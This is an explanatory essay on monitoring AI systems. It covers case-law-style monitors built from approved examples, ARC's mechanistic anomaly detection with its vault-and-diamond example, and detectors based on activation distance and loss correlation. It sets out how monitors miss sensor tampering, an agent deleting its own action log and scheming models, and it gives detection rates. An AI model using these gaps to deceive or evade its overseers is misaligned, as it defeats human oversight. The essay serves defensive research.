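The case base contains nobody at least as old as this person who was judged high risk, which it would need to force a high-risk judgment, and nobody with at least as many priors who was judged low risk, which it would need to force a low-risk one. In the table, the construction gives a 41-year-old with 6 priors. If a court then judges him high risk, the next undecided person is 42 and has 6 priors. If it judges him low risk, the next is 41 and has 7.

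The proof relies on ages and offences having no upper limit. If either is capped, a finite case base can be complete. The theorem therefore shows that a monitor must have gaps when both amounts can grow without limit, as they often can for software, but not that every monitor must have them.

### Mistakes and conflicts

Adding cases to a case base never removes a forced outcome. This is convenient when the earlier decisions are right, because nobody has to recheck them. But if one of them was a mistake, reviewers cannot fix it by adding correct decisions. The mistake still forces every outcome it forced before, and the case base becomes inconsistent.

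*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives a trade secrets example. One company loses its case even though its opponent deceived it. Another wins even though it was not deceived and had disclosed its secret to outsiders. Both companies had taken security measures, and both products could be reverse-engineered. Precedent then requires a third company, which was deceived and had also disclosed its secret, to both win and lose, because its claim is stronger than the winner's but weaker than the loser's.

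Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by the dates of the cases and the ranks of the courts, since a later court may have overruled an earlier one. Developers could do the same for a monitor, but only if they recorded who approved each example and when.

### Taking account of the court's reasons

The reason model describes a case by three things. X is the set of factors present, R is the set of factors the court relied on, and s is the outcome. The decision ranks R above everything that the losing side had in its favour. In symbols, where X⁻ is the set of factors in X that favoured the losing side,

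U < V whenever U ⊆ X⁻ and R ⊆ V.

A later court may decide a case either way as long as its decision does not contradict the rankings that earlier courts have established.

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an airline that refused to let a passenger bring a dog on board. The dog posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The dog was also an assistance animal and on a leash, and both facts favoured the passenger. Suppose the court rules for the passenger and says it relied only on the dog being an assistance animal. The next passenger also has an assistance dog that poses a risk, but this one is not on a leash.

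In the result model, the precedent does not decide the second passenger's case, because the leash, which counted in the first passenger's favour, is missing. In the reason model, the second passenger must win, because the first court ranked the need for an assistance animal above the risk and did not rely on the leash. Recording the reason for a decision therefore extends the precedent to cases that the facts and outcome alone would leave open. An examiner at the vault who noted why she had approved the lowering of a shutter would extend her precedent in the same way.

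This advantage lasts only if later courts respect the recorded reason. A court that dislikes the result could reinterpret the first ruling as also depending on the leash. Mullins shows that if courts may always do this, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, because the reason for every precedent becomes the full set of facts that favoured the winner. He would treat such reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling and constrain it.

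Counting the missing leash as a new factor for the airline might avoid the problem. Mullins accepts that this works for the dog but doubts that it works in general. Not having bribed anyone does not count in favour of a company accused of stealing a secret. If nobody recorded whether the dog was on a leash, a court should not automatically conclude that it was loose. Logs of an AI model's behaviour are likely to raise the same difficulty, since a missing entry may mean that something did not happen or that nobody recorded it.

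According to *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, Horty's first attempt to add dimensions also made the two models collapse into one. On a dimension with many values, almost any small change in the losing side's favour can be treated as a reason that the earlier court never weighed. For example, if the second dog were slightly dirtier than the first, the airline could claim to have a new argument. That paper proposes a fix, and *Modifying the reason model* proposes another.

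### An agent that deletes files

An invented example shows how the result model might apply to an AI agent. The agent manages files for a company, and its overseers describe each deletion by two dimensions. These are the number of files deleted, where fewer is better, and the user's instruction, where more explicit is better.

Suppose a reviewer has approved deleting 200 files on a fairly explicit instruction. The case for deleting 50 files on a more explicit instruction is stronger on both dimensions, so the approval covers that too. It does not settle whether deleting 5,000 files on a fairly explicit instruction is acceptable.

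An undecided case is different from a forbidden one. If the reviewer had also forbidden the deletion of 1,000 files on a vague instruction, her decision would force the same answer for 5,000 files on a vague instruction. But it would not decide the case of 5,000 files on a fairly explicit instruction, because the clearer instruction counts in the agent's favour. The model is also so strict that even 201 files would be undecided.

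More than one rule fits the reviewer's decisions, as with the lowered shutter at the vault. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that judges in this position choose between the rules on grounds such as justice or policy. The result model includes no such grounds, so the question stays open, and a monitor could pass it to a person.

### Acts that no dimension describes

Suppose the agent deletes 50 files on a very explicit instruction, and one of them is the only log of its own actions. Or suppose that, on an equally explicit instruction, it deletes no files but encrypts the whole disk and discards the key. On the overseers' dimensions, the first act counts as 50 files deleted and the second as none, so both are approved a fortiori.

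These acts are unprecedented in a deeper sense than the deletion of 5,000 files, because the dimensions leave out what makes them new. A monitor can raise an alarm about an undecided case, which appears as a gap in the case base. An undescribed act leaves no such gap, so the monitor approves it as confidently as it would a routine deletion.

The vault has examples of both. Suppose the overseers record only how many doors the AI closes, for how long, and what the cameras show. The new defence against the thief is undecided if it closes more doors than the AI did in any approved case. The tampering is undescribed because none of the recorded dimensions covers whether the camera picture is genuine.

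Overseers can add dimensions as they discover what they have missed, and the history of HYPO suggests that they would have to. CATO covered the same area of law with 148 cases, and twelve of its 26 factors have no counterpart in HYPO. These twelve include deception and reverse engineering, which are fairly obvious considerations in a trade secrets dispute. Bench-Capon expects new factors to emerge as people analyse more cases.

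But every added dimension gives a new case another way to fall short of an old one. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ different descriptions of a case, or about 67 million. With so many, a lawyer can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes an unwelcome precedent. A monitor with too few dimensions would therefore approve things it should not, while one with too many would leave almost everything undecided.

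The paper's remedy is to divide each case into smaller issues and apply precedents to each separately. For example, whether a company took security measures against outsiders depends on only two factors, so four decisions would cover every possibility. The paper estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle all the issues in the trade secrets domain. Overseers of the file agent could similarly decide separately whether the user authorised a deletion and whether anyone could reverse it, though they would still have to think of both issues.

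### Testing the model on real records

Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the result model on records connected with COMPAS, a commercial program that American authorities have used to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. They left out the program's own scores and used each person's age, sex, charge, prior offences, and time in jail and custody. The outcome was whether, within two years, the person committed another offence that led to a jail booking.

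Of the 5,873 records, only 473, or 8%, were consistent with the others. Two records contradict about three quarters of the inconsistent ones. One belongs to a 23-year-old man with a felony charge, 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. If the model treats him as a precedent, nobody with a less worrying record should reoffend either, but 1,765 such people did. The other belongs to a 49-year-old woman with a lesser charge, no priors and no days in jail, who did reoffend. Her case implies that everyone with a more worrying record should reoffend too, but 2,296 such people did not.

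The model fits these records badly because they describe what people did rather than what a court decided. A court that judges someone to be high risk commits itself to treating riskier people the same way. But as van Woerkom and colleagues point out, when a woman with no earlier offences commits one, this has very little influence on what other people do.

To test this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and prior offences, which lowered the consistency to 4%. They then replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule that other researchers had extracted from the COMPAS data. The rule predicts that a person will reoffend if they are 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three priors, or have more than three priors. After duplicates were removed, 907 cases remained. All were consistent, and just six landmarks forced the outcomes of the rest.

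| Age | Prior offences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | Will not reoffend |
| 24 | 3 | Will not reoffend |
| 20 | 0 | Will reoffend |
| 23 | 2 | Will reoffend |
| 68 | 4 | Will reoffend |
| 75 | 5 | Will reoffend |

Even this case base has gaps. It forces no prediction for a 70-year-old with 4 priors, although the rule gives one. Van Woerkom and colleagues closed all the gaps by grouping everyone over 100 together and adding one case, a person in that group with 4 priors for whom the rule predicts reoffending. This case forces the same prediction for everybody with 4 or more priors. Overseers could complete a case base for an AI agent just as quickly by deciding a few extreme cases, but they would have to be very sure of those decisions.

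The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The rule never treats a younger person with more priors more leniently than an older person with fewer, so its labels were bound to be consistent. The experiment shows that the model suits decisions made by a fortiori reasoning, but not that human reviewers would decide that way.

It also suggests that reviewers should not approve behaviour merely because it turned out well. Suppose the file agent deletes 5,000 files on a vague instruction and nobody happens to need them. If a reviewer approves this because it did no harm, her approval will cover every smaller deletion on any instruction at least as clear. She will have turned a lucky outcome into a precedent, as in the case of the 23-year-old who did not reoffend.

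A high consistency score can also mislead because cases that have little bearing on one another rarely conflict. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined 7,010 records about customers of a fictional telephone company, and tried two statistical methods for deciding which way each dimension points. Switching from the first method to the second raised consistency from 59% to 96%, but also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009, so about six in seven cases had no precedent on their own side. A monitor's developers would therefore need to check how much their case base covers as well as how consistent it is.

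### When dimensions depend on each other

The result model assumes that each dimension favours the same outcome whatever the values of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a counterexample about jogging. Rain and heat may each be a reason not to go, but someone might be glad to run in the rain on a hot day. If she once stayed at home because it was raining, the model would force the same decision when it is both raining and hot.

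Requiring a factor to always favour the same side can badly damage a case base. One dataset concerns a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. If the patient is staying in the hospital, it must be less than a certain distance away, and if the patient is only attending appointments, it must be at least that far. A long distance therefore helps some claimants and hurts others. In a simplified version of the data, the model had to count distance either for or against every claimant. A single refused claim then forced the refusal of every possible claim, including those from people entitled to the benefit.

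The file agent's dimensions have the same flaw, because deleting fewer files is usually safer, but not when the files depend on one another. Suppose the 200 files in the approved case made up a complete program that nobody used any more. Deleting 50 files from a similar program on a more explicit instruction is then approved a fortiori, but it may leave that program installed and broken.

Van Woerkom and colleagues removed the features that had no fixed direction from the benefit data and relabelled the cases without using them, which left 96,348 fully consistent cases. A program then searched for combinations of values that the case base left undecided, labelled each one with the known rule, and added it to the case base until no gaps remained. 19 landmarks were enough to decide every possible claim.

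Overseers of an AI agent could run a similar search for undecided combinations and rule on them before the agent encounters them. They would have to supply the answers themselves, since they have no known rule to consult. The search would soon find the deletion of 5,000 files but never the encrypted disk, because it can only combine values of the dimensions it has.

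## Can a monitor tell whether a model is acting for its usual reason?

A monitor that compares recorded features will miss the camera tampering if nobody thought to record whether the picture was genuine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and Xu developed the vault example, hopes for a monitor that doesn't need a list of features. This monitor would check whether the AI arrives at the prediction that the cameras will show a diamond in the same way as on the approved nights. Nobody has built it, and people who have worked on it disagree about whether anyone can.

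### What counts as an explanation

A prediction of a safe diamond needs explaining because it is so specific. The predicted images contain millions of pixels, agree across several cameras, and barely change over time. ARC wants an explanation that refers only to the finished network's weights and inputs. This excludes the explanation that developers trained the AI to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. If the network works like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same as long as the atoms do.

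Suppose a thief swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture does not change, but the usual explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed where they were, no longer accounts for it. Christiano argues that this explanation would fail even if the fake copied the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance planned to end in the same arrangement. He suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

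ARC looks for heuristic arguments about how a large network will behave, rather than proofs, which it does not expect to find. Heuristic arguments are estimates based on plausible assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated unless somebody has found a connection between them. A monitor could then check which parts of the argument still hold in a new case.

### Allowing for a few bad examples

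A real network probably has many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and the monitor does not know which of them are good. The overseers supply a single number, written ε (epsilon). It is an upper limit on how much of the behaviour in the trusted set could be due to bad reasons such as tampering. ARC's method then has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the model so often predicts that the diamond will appear safe on the trusted set.
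2. Choose an ε larger than the share of this behaviour that bad reasons could account for.
3. List every sub-explanation, meaning a version that keeps some of the reasons and leaves out others, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. When the model predicts a safe diamond on a new input, check whether each of these sub-explanations accounts for the prediction. If any of them fails, flag the input.

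Since the bad reasons add up to less than ε, the sub-explanation that contains all the good reasons and no bad ones must be on the list. The monitor cannot identify it, so it accepts a new night only if every sub-explanation on the list explains that night.

Suppose the trusted set covers 10,000 nights and, unlike the original examples, includes some attempted thefts. On four nights the AI traps a thief between two shutters, which is a rare but honest defence. One night of tampering was included by mistake.

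| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted nights | Flagged at ε = 0.001? | Flagged at ε = 0.0002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 0.96 | No | No |
| A thief finds the door locked and leaves | 0.0395 | No | No |
| The AI traps a thief between two shutters | 0.0004 | Yes | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |
| The AI uses a defence it has never used before | 0 | Yes | Yes |

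At ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation has to account for only 0.999 of the behaviour. The reasons other than the shutters and the tampering account for 0.9995, so a sub-explanation can leave out both, and the monitor flags both. At ε = 0.0002, a sub-explanation has to account for 0.9998. It can still leave out the tampering, because the remaining reasons account for 0.9999, but it can't leave out the shutters, because without them the total is only 0.9996. Every sub-explanation on the list therefore includes the shutters, and the monitor does not flag that defence.

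When each night has exactly one reason, as here, the monitor flags a reason if its share is no larger than ε. The overseers therefore need an ε of at least 0.0001 but below 0.0004. If they chose 0.00005, the tampering would pass too. If tampering had been more common in the trusted set than the shutters, no value would have worked. The monitor will flag a defence that is absent from the trusted set whatever the value of ε, because the defence's share is zero and a sub-explanation can leave it out and still explain just as much of the trusted set.

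The method can also raise false alarms when nothing has changed. Christiano imagines a network with a billion equally common reasons for predicting a safe diamond and an ε of one in a billion. Each reason is then small enough to leave out, so the monitor flags every night. He considers this manageable because the overseers could clean the trusted set well enough to justify a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the various reasons about as often as the trusted examples did. He is more cautious about how the method divides an explanation into parts. Leaving out a reason has to be like leaving a term out of a sum. If the method could pick out individual nights, it could always construct a sub-explanation to suit the night being tested, and the test would be meaningless.

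### When the AI should do something unusual

The last row of the table shows why Christiano warned that a monitor might treat a creative defence like tampering. He concedes, under the heading "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons", that the method may work too well in this respect, but gives three reasons for pursuing it anyway.

An AI restricted to familiar reasons could still be very capable. It could carry out plans that no human understands, provided the diamond ends up on camera by the same mechanism as before. For example, it might deter thieves so effectively that none ever came, but it would be much less useful once a thief was inside.

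He also points out that for some purposes it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them. Xu described such a routine to Filan. The monitor starts with a list of every mechanism that was active in training and flags anything else. People inspect what it flags and add the harmless mechanisms to the list, which would grow much as case law does. Xu thinks this suits a world that changes slowly, in which the AI does not need to do things people cannot understand. Christiano adds that it may fail if people cannot judge the flagged behaviour. It may also miss a model that was scheming all along, since such a model could be said to act for its usual reason when it finally carries out its plan.

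Christiano gives the most weight to the reply that the monitor could be more precise about what has to be normal. When a reader objected that a new cancer drug cannot cure anyone "for the normal reason", Christiano agreed that nobody should ask for that. The patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that she is healthy, but she may be healthy for a new reason. Xu's distinction between "for the normal reason" and "for any reason" is the same idea, and Christiano and Xu proposed a way to make it exact.

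### Two sensors

Christiano sees no way to draw the distinction if the camera is the only sensor, because "the normal reason for the picture" could refer to any point in the chain of causes, from the absence of thieves to the light entering the lens. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate that registers its weight, the overseers can refer to the point where the causes of the two readings meet. The causes meet at the diamond on a quiet night and on a night when the AI fights off a thief, but not on the night of the tampering, because someone had to fake the picture and the weight separately.

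Xu explained the method to Filan with a numerical example. In the trusted set, the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor reports it half the time. Both sensors report it together half the time, rather than the quarter expected if they were unrelated, because the diamond causes both readings. Each sensor occasionally malfunctions, but both may malfunction together in only one in a thousand cases. An explanation that leaves out joint malfunctions would still account for 99.9% of the behaviour.

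On a new night, the monitor looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the agreement between the sensors in the trusted set and also explains tonight's camera and plate readings separately. It then checks whether this sub-explanation must also account for the two readings occurring together. If not, the monitor raises an alarm.

When a new defence has kept the diamond in place, a sub-explanation must include that defence to explain either sensor's reading. It must also include the link from the diamond to both sensors, because that link produced nearly all the agreement in the trusted set. The defence and the link together explain why both sensors report a diamond, so the monitor does not flag the night, even though the defence is new. After tampering, a sub-explanation can include the faked picture and the faked weight but leave out the rare case of both sensors going wrong at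 once. It then does not explain why the sensors agree, so the monitor flags the night.

The method's odd step is to explain each reading without explaining the pair, which Xu conceded sounds absurd. It makes sense only if an explanation is a set of statistical links that doesn't automatically include every logical consequence. ARC would have to develop such explanations for the method to work.

In Xu's example of what the method should achieve, there are five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the thief. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. An AI choosing the cheapest way to get two good readings will spend two dollars on faking them rather than three on the wall. The monitor should reject the two-dollar plan and accept the wall, even if no example in the trusted set contains a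 wall.

Filan suggested that a single cause, the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe, could explain both the faked picture and the faked weight if the AI is good at getting what it wants. Xu replied that an explanation would need more detail, since the wish changes nothing until the AI has interfered with each sensor, but he admitted he found this part confusing. He also said the method ties the meaning of "safe" to the sensors in the trusted set. If the overseers installed a sixth camera, the AI would ignore it when choosing actions until they had collected new examples with all six.

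Researchers could test such ideas in much simpler worlds. One of ARC's suggestions uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. In every trusted example, a sensor near one corner detects a live cell, and exactly 200 steps later a sensor near the opposite corner detects one too, because a single glider has passed both. The monitor would have to distinguish this from a case in which two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

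### Nanobots and drills

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and afterwards published his doubts in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, when no trusted example contains nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi asks whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would group this battle with an ordinary quiet night and still exclude the camera tampering.

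Matolcsi's former colleagues at ARC agree that a monitor working only from examples would wrongly flag some events like this, but they disagree with him about how many. He expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different kind of drill, while they think it would take something much more outlandish. He is not sure they really disagree, because nobody knows what the algorithm would look like, so nobody can work out what it would flag. Jacob Hilton, a senior researcher at ARC, replied under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, although Christiano still seemed to think that ARC could overcome them.

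ARC has often avoided the boundary problem by studying an easier case, in which developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they do not, and both do the same task. An anomaly occurs when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The monitor has to detect this without waiting for the slow model, perhaps by matching parts of the fast model to parts of the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that such matches exist. For example, a strong chess program often chooses the same move as a search through every possible continuation would, but he cannot imagine matching the program's internal activity to steps in that search.

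### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi left, ARC's main idea for handling new but harmless behaviour was a test he regards as a descendant of the two-sensor method. Tampering that is only half done tends to make the sensors disagree. If the AI fakes the camera picture but not the weight, the camera shows a diamond while the plate registers no weight. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the thief may get away with the diamond, but then both sensors show that it is gone. The monitor would therefore delete various parts of the AI's plan and predict the readings each time. If any version of the plan makes the sensors contradict each other, the monitor flags the plan.

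In principle, the nanobot battle would pass this test. If half the AI's swarm were missing, the robber might win, but the sensors would give consistent readings of the result. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and could sometimes be useful, but he sees four weaknesses.

Nobody knows how to carry out the method as ARC intends, and Matolcsi does not see why it needs ARC's theory of explanations. Researchers could delete parts of a plan at random, or add noise to the AI's internal activity, and look for contradictions. He thinks such experiments are promising in their own right.

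The number of partial plans also grows exponentially. A plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ subsets, more than a quadrillion. This worries him less, because an efficient search might find a contradiction without trying them all.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI might hire people, or build another AI, to do the tampering. Deleting part of this plan could mean that nobody gets hired, and then the sensors correctly show an empty vault. ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understands it, is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. One part might be that the hired people will fake the picture, and another that they will fake the weight. But the explanation of an honest defence also has parts, including the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted readings would still make sense without gravity.

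Finally, the test can wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose the thief plans to take the diamond and fake the readings, and the AI protects both the diamond and the sensors. If the monitor deletes half of the AI's actions, the thief may fake one sensor but not the other. The readings then contradict each other, and the monitor flags the defence. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. It seems a large gap in a test meant to spare honest defences, since a competent thief would have good reason to target the sensors.

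### Finding the explanation

Every version of the proposal assumes that somebody can find the explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes two bets behind the organisation's current plan. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

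Matolcsi objected that some facts have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because people do, and nothing in its weights explains why people do. A monitor has to accept such facts as given. But if it may also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will explain away the deception it is supposed to catch. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about the data for granted, the simpler the better. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but the statement that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the plan look more ambitious. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to discuss it.

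Even if it had an explanation, the monitor would have to work out quickly which reason applies to a given input. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is about this problem. Christiano illustrates it with a test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every x. A few numbers that are not prime, such as 561, also pass for every x, but for an entirely different reason. In this case a small change to the test separates the two kinds of number. In 2022 Christiano knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test like this, but he could not show that there would always be one.

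### Is there a working algorithm?

There is no working algorithm for ARC's monitor. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and treats it mostly as a low priority. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic. Xu's expectations were already low in 2023, when he told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing".

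ARC has concentrated instead on the explanations themselves. Its main recent result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple neural network in which each layer feeds into the next. The paper estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from known statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate how these statistics change at each layer. The usual method, sampling, runs many random inputs through the network and averages the results. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

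The result is relevant to the monitor because ARC's early attempts to detect backdoors used a simple form of the same calculation. But the main experiments used untrained networks with random weights and inputs from a known mathematical distribution, whereas a vault AI would have learned a great deal from data that nobody can describe exactly. Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

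There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from a finished network. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a monitor could not recover the reasons for the network's behaviour by examining them. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure in the network as it forms during training. A company could not simply add such a monitor to a model it had already trained.

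Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for networks trained on real data. He still believes that good explanations would help developers define what they want in terms of the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind the two sensors. But he says ARC has not spent much time on that idea recently, because finding any explanation at all is probably the harder problem. Other researchers have built detectors that compare a model's internal activity with trusted examples without trying to explain it. Johnston and colleagues found that theirs worked well on some tasks but not all.

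## How well do detectors built from trusted examples work?

Detectors built from trusted examples score each output by how well it fits those examples and flag poor fits. Some measure how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on the trusted examples. Others test whether the output relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples do. Both can be very good at catching bad behaviour that researchers have planted in a model, but few tests measure how often they would flag behaviour that is new but harmless.

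### Measuring distance from the trusted examples

When a neural network processes an input, each of its internal units produces a number called an activation. A detector can record these numbers for every trusted example and work out their averages. It could then measure the straight-line distance between a new input's activations and the averages. But some activations vary widely in normal operation while others hardly change, and many rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

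D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the list of each activation's average over the trusted set. Σ is a table of how much each activation varies across the trusted set and how closely each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to kinds of deviation that are common among the trusted examples and more to those that are rare.

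Suppose a detector tracks two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One new input produces activations of 2 and 2, and another produces 2 and −2. Both inputs are a straight-line distance of about 2.8 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because trusted examples almost never have one high activation and one low, while they quite often have two high ones.

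### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tried this measure and many others on "quirky" language models. They trained the models on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other topics, and put a character's name in each question. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it was Bob. In one addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, and the detectors had to flag Bob's.

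Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous example a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. EleutherAI, the research group that created the quirky models, had reached an average of 0.95 in an earlier version of the test. But a detector could do well in that version by detecting whether the question contained the word "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for those who behave like Bob. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others.

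They also drew the trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test set from the hardest quarter, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would flag Alice's hard questions along with Bob's.

Detectors did best when they could use the whole unlabelled test set before scoring it, which Johnston and colleagues call the offline setting. The best offline detector combined Mahalanobis distance with a search for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, two small open language models. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted set and must score each new example as it arrives. The best online averages were 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. These lower figures apply to a monitor that has to stop a theft in progress, because it works online.

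The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each of four tasks, the table shows the average AUROC across all detectors and the best detector's AUROC.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
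| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every model and task. The "best" columns overstate the performance an overseer could expect, because the overseer would have to choose a detector without knowing which would perform best. Trying more detectors did not help much. Most of those that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some of their scores.

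Llama did not learn Bob's rules properly on some tasks, which may partly explain its poor results, but it did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population and sentiment questions. In a later update, EleutherAI reported that detection depended largely on the distance between a model's average activations for Alice and Bob, which was smaller in Llama. The group concluded that its detectors might not reliably detect important anomalous behaviour, and gave the work a lower priority.

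### What distance leaves out

More generally, distance-based detection can fail when a network's activations for new inputs resemble those for familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two were much the same.

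Sometimes the activations do differ, but only in a few respects among hundreds. When Li and colleagues used samples of the unfamiliar pictures to find the most informative directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection worse for others. A monitor's developers have no samples of behaviour they have not yet seen, so they cannot choose the directions in advance.

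Larger networks learn more distinctions, which helps, but progress is slow. Li and colleagues tested a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet. A simple classifier could not fully separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones using the network's activations, even when it was trained on samples of both.

The vault AI could have the same problem. If its training never required it to tell a real diamond from a good fake, it might process both in the same way, and a distance-based detector would then miss a swap. But a new defence against a thief might produce very unusual activations, because the AI would be tracking a moving person for the first time. Distance depends on what the network has learned to represent, which may not match what the overseers care about.

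### Does any trusted example explain the output?

Keenan and colleagues compare examples by how the network's output for each one depends on its weights. If the network classifies two pictures as "aeroplane" because it detects wings in both, a small change to the weights that weakens the wing detector should lower its confidence in both answers. If it classifies a picture as "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard, different changes to the weights should affect its confidence.

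The method tracks a quantity called the loss, which is low when a network gives a particular answer confidently and rises as its confidence falls. It has five steps:

1. Record the network's own answer to every trusted example and every new input, whether or not the answer is right.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, while pulling them back towards their original values and towards good performance on a separate set of clean examples.
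3. Measure the loss for each recorded answer under the changed weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Keenan and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions for image networks and 1,000 for language models.
5. Calculate how closely the losses for each new input rise and fall with those for each trusted example, average the results, and flag the input if the average is too low.

If z₁, …, zₙ are the trusted examples and ℓ(x) is the series of losses recorded for input x, the score is

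Score(x) = (1/n) × [Corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(z₁)) + … + Corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zₙ))]

Corr is the ordinary correlation, which is 1 when two series move together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A low score means the trusted examples do not explain the output.

The following table uses invented numbers for three pictures that a network classifies as "aeroplane". Only one of them is in the trusted set, so the score of a new picture is its correlation with that one.

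| Picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Dog with a checkerboard in the corner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

To calculate the score, the detector subtracts each row's average from its entries, multiplies the new picture's results by the trusted picture's, and adds the products. For the new aeroplane, this gives 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.04. The detector then divides this sum by the square root of the two rows' sums of squares multiplied together. Those sums are 0.05 and 0.04, so the aeroplane's score is 0.04 / √(0.05 × 0.04) = 0.89. The dog's products are 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, which add up to 0, so its score is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would pass the aeroplane and flag the dog.

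For image networks, Keenan and colleagues found it better to average the correlations within each category and keep the highest average. A picture of an aeroplane only has to resemble the trusted aeroplanes, not the trusted frogs.

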